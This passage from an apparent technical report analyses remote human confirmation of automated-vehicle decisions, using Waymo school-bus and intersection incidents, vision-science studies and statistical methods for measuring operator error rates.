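The last item requires more than a glance. An automated vehicle accelerating from rest at 2 meters per second squared takes five seconds to travel 25 meters, roughly enough to clear a four-lane street. In that time, a car on the cross street going 30 mph covers 67 meters. If the operator last looked at the cross street ten seconds before the automated vehicle set off, relevant traffic could have been up to 201 meters away at that moment. Only the automated vehicle's own sensors can do this check in time.

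Permission to cross should expire only if the car has not yet entered the intersection. A car that stopped halfway across because its permission had run out would create a new hazard. Once inside, it should normally clear the intersection, braking only for something in its path or a new order to stop.

### Whether the car can reject a wrong answer

All the companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". Zoox went further, saying that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the operator's information was out of date.

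The assurance that the vehicle always rejects unsafe advice is credible when the sensors can detect the danger, such as an oncoming van. It is much less credible when the advice is wrong about the fact the car asked about, because the software usually asks when it cannot determine that fact confidently. The office points to a case in Austin where a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after receiving a wrong answer. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that the vehicle does not always reject unsafe advice.

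Better software could still reject some wrong answers about facts by keeping its own estimate and combining it with the reply. Suppose that the car puts the chance that going is wrong at p, that operators permit a share m of wrong entries, and that they refuse a share f of safe ones. After a permissive answer, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new estimate of

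pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With m = 5% and f = 2%, a car whose estimate started at 1% ends at about 0.05%, and going has an expected cost of about 5. A car that started at 30% ends at about 2.1%, and going has an expected cost of about 214. That car should get a second opinion before it moves, but software that replaces its own estimate with the operator's answer would treat both cars the same way.

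For the car that started at 30%, a second permissive answer would lower the probability to about 0.1% if the two operators' mistakes were independent. They often would not be, since both operators would see the same glare through the same cameras. Evidence from another source, such as cars on the cross street that keep going without stopping, may be more useful than a second operator's answer.

Waymo does not appear to have said whether its software combines the estimates in this way. A company could test its assurance by giving cars false answers in simulation or on a closed track and counting how many go. The test would need to use scenes that made the car ask for help. Calling a bright red light "unlit" would be an easy test to pass and would prove little, because a car that saw the light clearly would have had no reason to ask.

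### The officer hidden from view

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over their behavior at intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

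*Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026), a Chinese summary of the regulator's notice, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped after an officer's gesture. The defect affects cars with software older than a September 17 update, so the fix probably began to reach cars about seven weeks before Waymo finished installing it.

These accounts do not include where or when the collision happened. *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a crash report to NHTSA, describes an event that fits them and may be the collision behind the recall, but the match is not established. One morning in May, a Waymo car in Austin came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear, then drove into the intersection, where it and a passenger car collided. The report lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries, and it confirms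 that the automated system was engaged. If this is the collision behind the recall, about four months passed between the crash and the first corrected software.

None of the published accounts of the recall mentions a remote operator. The software may have wrongly judged that the car could go, without requesting an operator's confirmation, or an operator may have played some part. The case is therefore not evidence that remote confirmation failed, but it does show a problem that any confirmation at such an intersection would face.

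Suppose a car does ask, while the officer is waving it through. The operator studies the video for six seconds. In the fifth second the officer raises a palm to stop the car, and half a second later a truck pulls across and hides the officer. The operator then answers that the officer is waving, which was true when the car asked. The car receives this "yes" after the officer has withdrawn permission, with no officer in view and perhaps an open road ahead. A ten-second time limit would not have stopped the car, but a rule that ended the permission when the officer disappeared from view would have.

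When the car loses sight of an officer directing it, the software should cancel any permission to go but keep any order to stop, so the car stays where it is in both cases. Claims Journal does not say whether the officer in the collision had told the car to stop or to go, but under this rule the car would not have entered the intersection based on a gesture it could no longer see.

A prohibition that never ended would leave the car stranded after the officer had left. The software needs a list of events that end the prohibition, such as a clear wave from the officer or a working green light with nobody left in the intersection. Checking whether the prohibition should end is a good use for a remote operator, who can look back through the video and see the officer walk to a patrol car and leave.

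Waymo had a similar problem a year earlier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars should have treated those signals as a prohibition on moving until the signals were switched off. Waymo released a software fix, but Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 after more cases of cars passing stopped school buses, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

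## How and why operators give wrong answers

In the best-documented case of a remote operator giving a wrong answer, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent an operator a question about the bus, the operator answered incorrectly, and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account in March.

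### The bus on East Oltorf Street

East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, and no median. At about 7:55 in the morning, the bus was stopped in the right westbound lane with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

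Three cars then passed between the bus and the Waymo, in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went by on its right, and then an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

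The operator's question was about a bus, but the task was much like answering one about an intersection. The car had stopped, the road ahead was open, and the operator had to report a fact that determined whether the car had the right to go. An operator who overlooks a police officer at a dark signal would make the same kind of mistake.

Network delay does not explain the operator's wrong answer, because the stop arms were out before the car sent its question and were still out when it passed. Overseas staffing, which Senator Markey's office criticizes partly because of latency and licensing, does not explain it either, because this operator was in Michigan.

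NTSB has not said why the operator answered "No". The operator may have missed the lights, inferred from the passing cars that the signals were off, misread the two-part question, or selected the wrong answer by accident. The operator may also have seen the signals but thought that oncoming traffic could ignore them, as Texas law allows where a median or barrier divides the road. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. For example, better video would help an operator who couldn't see the stop arms, but not one who misunderstood the law. A recording of the operator's screen and an interview would probably rule out most of these explanations.

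Some coverage went further than the evidence. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), attributes a finding to NTSB, but the article says the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. NTSB opened the investigation in January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. NTSB does not appear to have published any further findings by early December 2026.

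### A different fault in the software

A month before this event, Waymo had recalled its cars' software over school buses, but for a fault that could occur without human error. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to its recall report to NHTSA, a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then moved off to make room because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus.

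The first known case of the fault was on September 22, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, and to no collisions. It finished installing a correction on 3,067 vehicles on November 17, eight weeks before the event on East Oltorf Street.

In January, the car stayed where it was until the operator replied, which suggests that it moved because of the answer rather than the recalled fault. But "human error" is an incomplete description, because the software also contributed. It could not tell on its own, in clear daylight, that a bus with strobing lights and two extended stop arms was active, and it did not reject the operator's wrong answer.

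On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the recall solved the problem and what caused the incidents after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

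The later incidents could have come from an inadequate correction, another software fault, or more wrong answers by operators. NHTSA has not published a breakdown. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, before the January event, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked for the time of each request for assistance and all video of an operator's involvement. Such records would distinguish between these explanations, but the letter covered only incidents up to its own date.

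Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. Koopman says the reports come mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone has to see the violation happen.

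### The red light in San Francisco

An earlier case happened at an intersection in San Francisco in January 2024, when a Waymo car waiting at a red light started to move. According to the company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), the car entered the intersection, detected a moped on the cross street and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. They did not touch, and the report lists no injuries.

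The crash report does not mention a remote operator, but a March 2024 Forbes article, quoted in Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, reported that Waymo itself attributed the movement to an operator's incorrect command. No outside investigator seems to have confirmed this, and the public accounts do not include what the operator saw or was asked.

If Waymo's explanation is right, the car acted on an operator's wrong answer about the signal, then detected the danger with its own sensors and braked. The braking may have prevented a collision, but the rider still had to react to a car that should not have been there, and fell. Checking for traffic after the car has started to enter the intersection is a poor substitute for getting the right answer about the light.

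Waymo filed the report because a passenger said the moped might have been damaged. If the cross street had been empty, the same wrong answer would probably have left no public record. The two cases show that operators give wrong permissions, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### When the right answer is almost always "go"

Koopman considers mistakes inevitable, especially when operators must suddenly judge an unusual and risky scene under time pressure. This is an opinion, but experiments in other fields support much of it. Research on remote vehicle operators has mostly dealt with remote driving and workstation design, and no published experiment seems to measure how often operators wrongly permit a stopped car to cross. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who examine images for something rare and important, such as airport screeners and radiologists.

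In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no tool" and stopped searching sooner.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such decisions, explains how this can happen without any loss of eyesight or skill. Each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies from picture to picture, but its average is higher when a target is present. The observer reports a target if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the two averages, with and without a target, are three standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, the observer misses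 about 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of empty pictures. If the observer raises the cut-off by one standard deviation, misses increase to about 30% and false alarms fall to 0.6%.

When 1% of pictures contain a target, that change in cut-off reduces the total number of mistakes from nearly 7 per 100 pictures to about 1. It is the right choice for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, but not for a remote operator, because a wrong permission is far worse than a wrong refusal. A company that rates its operators by their percentage of correct answers would encourage the wrong cut-off.

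In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff challenged this interpretation. They let volunteers correct their previous response, and many did, because they had seen the target but had pressed the usual button too quickly. An "undo" button would let operators correct such slips. It is easy to add, and the car has to check its surroundings before it moves anyway. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that the option to correct did not remove the problem when volunteers searched more realistic images of baggage. An undo button is therefore worth having for slips of the hand, but it does not help an operator who never noticed the officer.

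Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This study is probably the most applicable to remote operators, because its subjects were trained, the work was real and the images were the same in both conditions.

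In remote confirmation, the rare target is a reason for the vehicle to stay stopped. Such reasons may be much rarer than the targets in these experiments, because a cautious company can sensibly send requests even if more than 99.9% of them prove unnecessary. In a power failure, an operator might confirm dozens of dead signals before the first one with an officer beside it. The 5% rate of wrong permissions assumed in the earlier cost examples may therefore be too low.

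However, a school bus's stop arms are large, red and designed to attract attention, so operators should miss them less often than radiologists miss a faint shape in a complicated image. The comparison with radiology is closer for an officer at the edge of the video or a flashing lamp in low sun, which are harder to see. In the Austin case, it would help to know how often operators are asked about active signals and how often the right answer is "yes". If most of these requests concern parked buses, operators may have got into the habit of answering "no".

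Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. Most failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and the volunteers learned at once whether they had been right. The volunteers then kept a better cut-off when targets became rare again. An operations center could run similar practice using recorded scenes in which many of the cars should stay put. It would have to do this in quiet periods, because operators would have no time to spare during a surge.

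### Misleading cues from the software and from other drivers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

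These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Grading a mammogram also takes finer judgment than deciding whether a lamp is lit. Even so, the drop among experts is large enough to justify hiding the car's guess until the operator has answered. It also suggests that experience reduces the problem but does not remove it.

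People may also fail to notice what the software leaves out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with instruments to watch. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events that the instruments showed but the aid failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

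The students were novices, and an operator sees real video, but the experiment supports giving that video priority over the car's three-dimensional picture. A narrow prompt may have a similar effect, because an operator asked only about the traffic light has less reason to look for an officer directing traffic.

Other drivers can also mislead an operator. By the time the operator in Michigan replied, four cars had passed the bus. In *Collective Behavior in Road Crossing Pedestrians* (2010), Faria, Krause and Krause observed people waiting to cross a road and found that they were 1.5 to 2.5 times more likely to step out once someone beside them had. Following others is often reasonable, since they may have seen something useful. A remote operator who sees several cars drive on might likewise take this as evidence that the bus's signals are off, though it is not known whether that happened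 in Austin.

How drivers behave is good evidence about a signal only where they usually obey it. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, so a few cars passing a bus are weak evidence that its stop signals are off. Cross traffic is also an imperfect guide to what a traffic light shows. Several drivers stopping and taking turns is fairly strong evidence that the light is dead, because few people would do that at a green light. Drivers going straight through is weaker evidence that the light is working, since some people fail to stop at dead signals too.

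### Joining the scene late and in a hurry

A remote operator starts with a stopped car and an unfamiliar street, and hasn't watched the intersection come closer as a driver has. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated each car's speed relative to their own car. Placement improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, then leveled off, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

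If remote operators are like the participants, an operator who answers after four seconds may have an incomplete idea of where everything is and a poor idea of how fast it is moving. This is another reason to let the car judge gaps in traffic. But an operator who only has to read a traffic light does not need the whole layout and may need much less time. Operators can also replay the video, which the participants could not, although searching several camera views takes longer than searching one.

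In their review, *Updating Our Understanding of Situation Awareness in Relation to Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that findings about drivers inside a car do not transfer directly to remote operators, because remote operators lack the physical sensations of being in the car and may have to deal with one vehicle after another. On their account, the figures from Lu and colleagues are more likely to be too short than too long for an operator who must also find out which city and lane the car is in.

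Time pressure makes a late start worse. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% of scans to about 27%. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study was a small pilot with 60 scans at each speed, and reading a scan takes minutes, not seconds. Still, rushing would probably also increase misses on video of an intersection.

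Even without a formal deadline, an operator could feel rushed by a visible count of waiting cars, a target for average response time, or the sight of traffic building up behind the vehicle. The Austin car had no passenger to complain about the delay, but vehicles were moving around it, and NTSB has not published how long the operator took. A company can show the queue only to supervisors, who can call in more people. It should also avoid paying or ranking operators by speed alone, since the quickest way to handle a request is to give the usual answer.

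### Long shifts and mixed queues

Attention to a dull task can decline within half an hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, once a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate rose only slightly after that.

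Remote operators do not have to notice that a car needs help, because the request appears on their screen. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to monitoring a fleet remotely than to remote confirmation. It may still apply to a long run of nearly identical requests, where the operator has to notice the one scene that differs.

Fatigue over a whole shift is the larger concern for a service that runs all night. *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) combined studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found the risk about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Those studies did not measure wrong answers about traffic lights, and the figure does not separate tiredness from other differences between the shifts, but it gives a company reason to compare its own operators' errors by hour of the day and by hours worked. The Austin request arrived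 at 8:55 a.m. Michigan time, when an operator might be starting a day shift or finishing a night one, and NTSB has not said which.

Operators also switch between kinds of work. At Waymo, the same pool may check whether a cabin is clean and then decide whether a bus is loading children. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (Rogers and Monsell, 1995), volunteers alternated between two turns of classifying letters as vowels or consonants and two turns of classifying digits as odd or even. They were slower and made more errors on the first turn after each change, even though they knew it was coming. More than a second of preparation reduced the delay but did not remove it.

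The delays were fractions of a second, which hardly matter for a stopped car. Errors matter more, particularly if an operator reuses a rule or a button from the previous request. An operator who has just confirmed that a car in one state may proceed could apply that state's rule to a car in another.

Sending each operator a run of similar requests from one city would reduce the switching, but it would also create long series of identical answers, and people miss the exception in such a series. A reasonable compromise is to keep each operator on one city and one set of rules, vary the scenes, and mix in practice cases where the car should stay stopped. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on remote operators, so a company that adopts it should compare error rates before and after.

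## Measuring how much safety the confirmation adds

A company that wants to compare operators, prompts or shifts needs an error rate. The share of questions that operators answer correctly is of little use when the right answer is almost always "go".

In an invented example, a fleet sends its remote operators 100,000 questions. The car should stay stopped in 2,000 of them and could safely and lawfully go in the other 98,000. The operators wrongly permit 20 of the 2,000 and wrongly refuse 1,960 of the 98,000, so they are right 98.02% of the time. Someone who pressed "go" every time without looking at the screen would be right 98% of the time.

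### Two error rates

The wrong-permission rate is the number of wrong permissions divided by the number of cases in which the car should have stayed stopped. For the operators in the example, it is 20 / 2,000, or 1%. The wrong-refusal rate is the number of wrong refusals divided by the number of cases in which the car could have gone. For the same operators, it is 1,960 / 98,000, or 2%. The person who always presses "go" has a wrong-permission rate of 100% and a wrong-refusal rate of 0%.

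A company could also divide the 20 wrong permissions by all 100,000 questions and advertise a rate of 0.02%. That figure is low mainly because few scenes require the car to stay. If an outage put officers at more intersections and doubled the share of such scenes, the figure would double too, even if the operators were just as careful.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but their overall accuracy can improve. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, volunteers found 58% of the targets when half the trials had one, but 40% when a tenth did. These figures imply that their overall accuracy rose from 78% to about 94%.

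Drivers watching videos of the road miss hazards more often when hazards are rare, and this is true of even the most dangerous hazards. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) showed this by combining the results of an earlier experiment with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. A company therefore can't assume that the scenes people miss are mostly harmless, and should measure wrong permissions separately for its most dangerous scenes.

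### When the car and the operator make the same mistake

To measure what the operator adds, a company also has to know what the car would have decided without asking. Suppose the car's best guess would wrongly permit crossing in 200 of the 2,000 unsafe cases and wrongly refuse it in 4,900 of the 98,000 safe ones. If the car always follows the operator's answer instead, wrong permissions fall from 200 to 20.

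A stricter rule lets the car go only if its own guess and the operator's answer both permit it. If their errors are independent, the operator will also be wrong in 1% of the 200 cases the car misjudges, leaving 2 wrong permissions. But if 16 of the operator's 20 errors fall among those 200 cases, 16 wrong permissions remain.

| Who decides | Wrong permissions if errors are independent | Wrong permissions if 16 errors coincide | Wrong refusals |
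|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 200 | 200 | 4,900 |
| Operator | 20 | 20 | 1,960 |
| Both must permit | 2 | 16 | 6,762 |

(The last figure assumes that their wrong refusals are independent.)

With 16 shared errors, the operator is wrong in 8% of the cases that the car misjudges and in only about 0.2% of the rest. Although the correlation between their errors is only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, eight times as many wrong permissions get through as would if their errors were independent. A company that multiplies 10% by 1% and announces a combined error rate of 0.1% could easily be understating the true rate by the same factor.

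A blocked camera is the simplest shared cause of error. If a truck or dirt hides an officer from the car's cameras, the operator can't see the officer either. Suppose the view is poor in 200 of the 2,000 scenes. The car misjudges 110 of these and the operator misjudges 16. In the 1,800 clear scenes, the car misjudges 90 and the operator 4. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 9 wrong permissions remain when both must permit the crossing, compared with 2 if their errors were independent across all 2,000 scenes.

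The car and the operator can also make the same mistake because the screen displays the car's guess, because other drivers' behavior misleads both, or because the company misread the traffic law and put that misreading into both its software and its training manual. Training data can also lead them to share mistakes. Motional told Senator Markey that path plans its staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data". This is a sensible way to reduce requests, but if operators habitually misread some type of scene, software trained on their answers may learn the misreading. The software and the operators will then agree more often without being right more often.

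Requiring agreement also adds 4,802 wrong refusals in the example. At the costs used for the rule on when to ask (10,000 for a wrong entry and 20 for a wrong refusal), these refusals cost about 96,000. If errors are independent, requiring agreement prevents 18 more wrong permissions than letting the operator decide, which saves 180,000. If 16 errors coincide, it prevents only 4 more, which saves 40,000, and the company would do better to let the operator decide. As a compromise, the car could overrule a permission only when its confidence that it must stay is fairly high, which would avoid many of the extra refusals.

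The choice therefore depends on the overlap, which a company can estimate fairly cheaply. It can collect 100 recorded scenes in which the car wrongly guessed that it could enter, mix them into operators' ordinary work, and count the operators' errors. They should make about one error if their errors are independent of the car's, and about eight if the overlap is as large as in the example.

### How many cases a claim needs

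Suppose a company claims a wrong-permission rate below 0.1%, and its operators make no errors in a test of n cases in which the car should stay stopped. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. It also warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless, and says readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a company that reports no operator mistakes.

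For a limit of 0.1%, n must be about 3,000. In the example, the car should stay stopped in only 2% of questions, so the company would need about 150,000 ordinary questions. A fleet that asks 1,000 a day would take five months to collect them, and by then the company would probably have changed its software or prompts. If the car should stay stopped in only one question in 1,000, the same fleet would need 3 million questions, which would take more than eight years to collect.

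Those figures assume that nobody makes an error. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the test needs 4,700 cases, and two errors raise the requirement to 6,300. A higher confidence level also requires more cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for levels other than 95%, and at 99% a test without errors needs about 4,600. A company should plan for more cases than the minimum, because good operators can fail a small test. Operators with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

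The cases also have to be varied. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and gender groups in drug trials. If 150 of the 3,000 cases involve officers directing traffic, a perfect score on those shows only that the error rate in those cases is probably below 2%. Requests from 30 cars about the same officer at the same corner provide much less evidence than 30 separate scenes, because whatever misled one operator may well mislead the others.

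### Finding out which answers were wrong

All of this depends on the company knowing the right answers. Operators' mistakes are hard to notice because the car usually crosses safely even when the operator was wrong to permit it.

A company can add seeded test questions to the operators' queue. These are recorded scenes with known answers, disguised as live requests. If each of Waymo's roughly 70 operators on duty received one stay-stopped scene an hour this way, the company would collect 3,000 cases within two days. The added scene would raise the share of stay-stopped scenes only from 2% to about 3.6% for an operator who answers 60 questions an hour.

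Frequent tests make operators look better than they are, because scenes that require the car to stay become less rare. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that the effect of rarity tends to be larger when targets are very rare. An examination in which half of the scenes require the car to stay is therefore a poor measure of performance in ordinary work. If the company permanently mixes tests into ordinary work, however, operators always work under test conditions, and the measured rate describes their performance fairly well. Operators may still learn to recognize the test recordings, perhaps from the weather, and take more care with them.

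Another method is to send some live questions to a second operator, who answers without seeing the first reply. This uses real scenes and current conditions, but it misses mistakes that both operators make. If the second operator repeats 12 of the 20 wrong permissions in the example, comparing the answers reveals only the other 8, and the measured rate is 0.4% instead of 1%. A supervisor also has to settle each disagreement and may be wrong too.

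Reviewers can also go through recordings afterward, with more time than the operator had. A purely random sample is inefficient because 3,000 of the 100,000 questions would include only 0.6 wrong permissions on average, and more often than not none. Oversampling scenes with officers, sirens or buses works better, with the results then weighted by how common each kind of scene is. Reviewers should also judge the answer before watching what happened next, because a safe crossing can make a careless answer seem reasonable and a crash can do the opposite.

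Reviewers usually depend on the same cameras as the car and the operator. May Mobility records its operators' screens but does not keep the raw video after the session. A screen recording is good evidence of whether the operator judged reasonably from what was visible, but if a truck hid the officer, a wrong permission will look correct in the recording. Video from outside the car, such as footage from the Austin school bus's cameras, avoids this problem. A company could similarly check a sample of answers against a city's traffic cameras or signal records.

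To measure what the operator adds, the company must compare the outcome with what the car would have done alone. It can record the car's best guess when it sends each question, but that guess understates the car's ability, because the car keeps collecting sensor data while it waits. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Suppose that with ten more seconds, the car in the example would have corrected 120 of its 200 mistakes by itself, leaving 80. If operators still made 20 mistakes, they would prevent 60 wrong permissions, rather than the 180 calculated from the car's first guess.

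A fairer comparison would be to withhold the operator's answer for ten seconds in a small random share of requests during quiet hours, and record what the car would have decided on its own by then. The car would stay stopped in the meantime, so the main drawback would be a short delay. Replaying recorded scenes in simulation avoids the delay, but the other road users in a recording cannot react if the simulated car moves when the real one stayed still.

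### Published audits and error rates

No company appears to have published how often its remote operators give permission wrongly. The seven that replied to Senator Markey gave no error rates, and all refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, so outsiders cannot estimate the rate of wrong permissions.

Their replies do show that they check their staff. Waymo measures operators by "correctness and handling time", and team leads use a sample of events in monthly coaching. Waymo also suspends an operator's certification immediately after a mistake until the person has had more training. The threat of suspension may encourage care, but it could also make operators refuse whenever they are in doubt, so Waymo would need to track both wrong approvals and wrong refusals to know its effect. Tesla's team leads audit randomly chosen help requests to check whether the operator took the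 correct action. At May Mobility, managers watch operators during their shifts, though people may work more carefully while being watched.

Motional wrote that it has had no crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Without the number of requests, the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the rate of such events. Zero events in 300 requests would be consistent with a true rate of 1%, while zero in 300,000 would put the upper limit at about 0.001%, provided the company could reliably detect near-misses.

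The only independent audit seems to be the one Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025. The certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's training and working practices over several months, visited an operations site for more than a day, and confirmed that the program follows the AVSC consortium's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo trains and supervises its operators as it describes. However, the announcement includes no error rate, and a program could follow every recommended procedure and still have a wrong-permission rate of, for example, 5%.

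Academic research does not fill the gap. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2023) tested a simulated remote assistance desk with 34 people who had engineering qualifications. In one task, a vehicle had stopped because a puddle reflected the surrounding buildings, and the participant had to look at the video and clear it to continue. Participants accepted the request in about 6 or 7 seconds and took roughly 30 more to complete it. They rated their understanding of the scene lower when they also had to do a memory task. The study did not measure wrong permissions, and this task could not have revealed any, because clearing the vehicle was always right.

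*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports missed alerts separately from wrong reactions to alerts. Its participants missed 25% of relevant alerts while monitoring vehicles and 52% while driving one remotely. These figures are a poor guide to remote confirmation because they come from a laboratory and because missing an alert is different from misjudging a scene already on the screen.

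Experts consulted for *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) thought that human error was less of a risk in remote assistance than in remote driving, because the operator does less. This is plausible for steering mistakes but less convincing for a yes-or-no question, where one wrong answer can send the car into an intersection.

### Why crash statistics cannot isolate the operator

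In Waymo's most recent comparison, its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers over the same distance. An earlier study of 56 million miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and the remote assistant together must be acceptably safe. Crash statistics are the right kind of evidence of this because they include the effects of what the operators got right or wrong. But they compare the whole system with human drivers, not with the same cars working without operators. They also cover every crossing, including those where the car never asked anyone. If the software improved while the operators became less careful, the totals could still get better.

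Waymo's cars have also had too few serious crashes to show whether confirmation helps, and this would be true even if investigators knew what every operator had answered. Waymo's 94% reduction corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo's cars had about 3.

Wrong permissions add very little to crash totals. If one wrong entry in 500 causes serious harm, as in the earlier cost example, the operators' 20 wrong permissions per 100,000 questions would lead to one serious crash per 2.5 million questions. If the operators' error rate doubled, there would be two. A company would need many millions of questions to detect this change in its crash statistics, but in 1,000 seeded stay-stopped scenes it would see about 20 errors instead of 10.

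## Staffing for ordinary days and for mass outages

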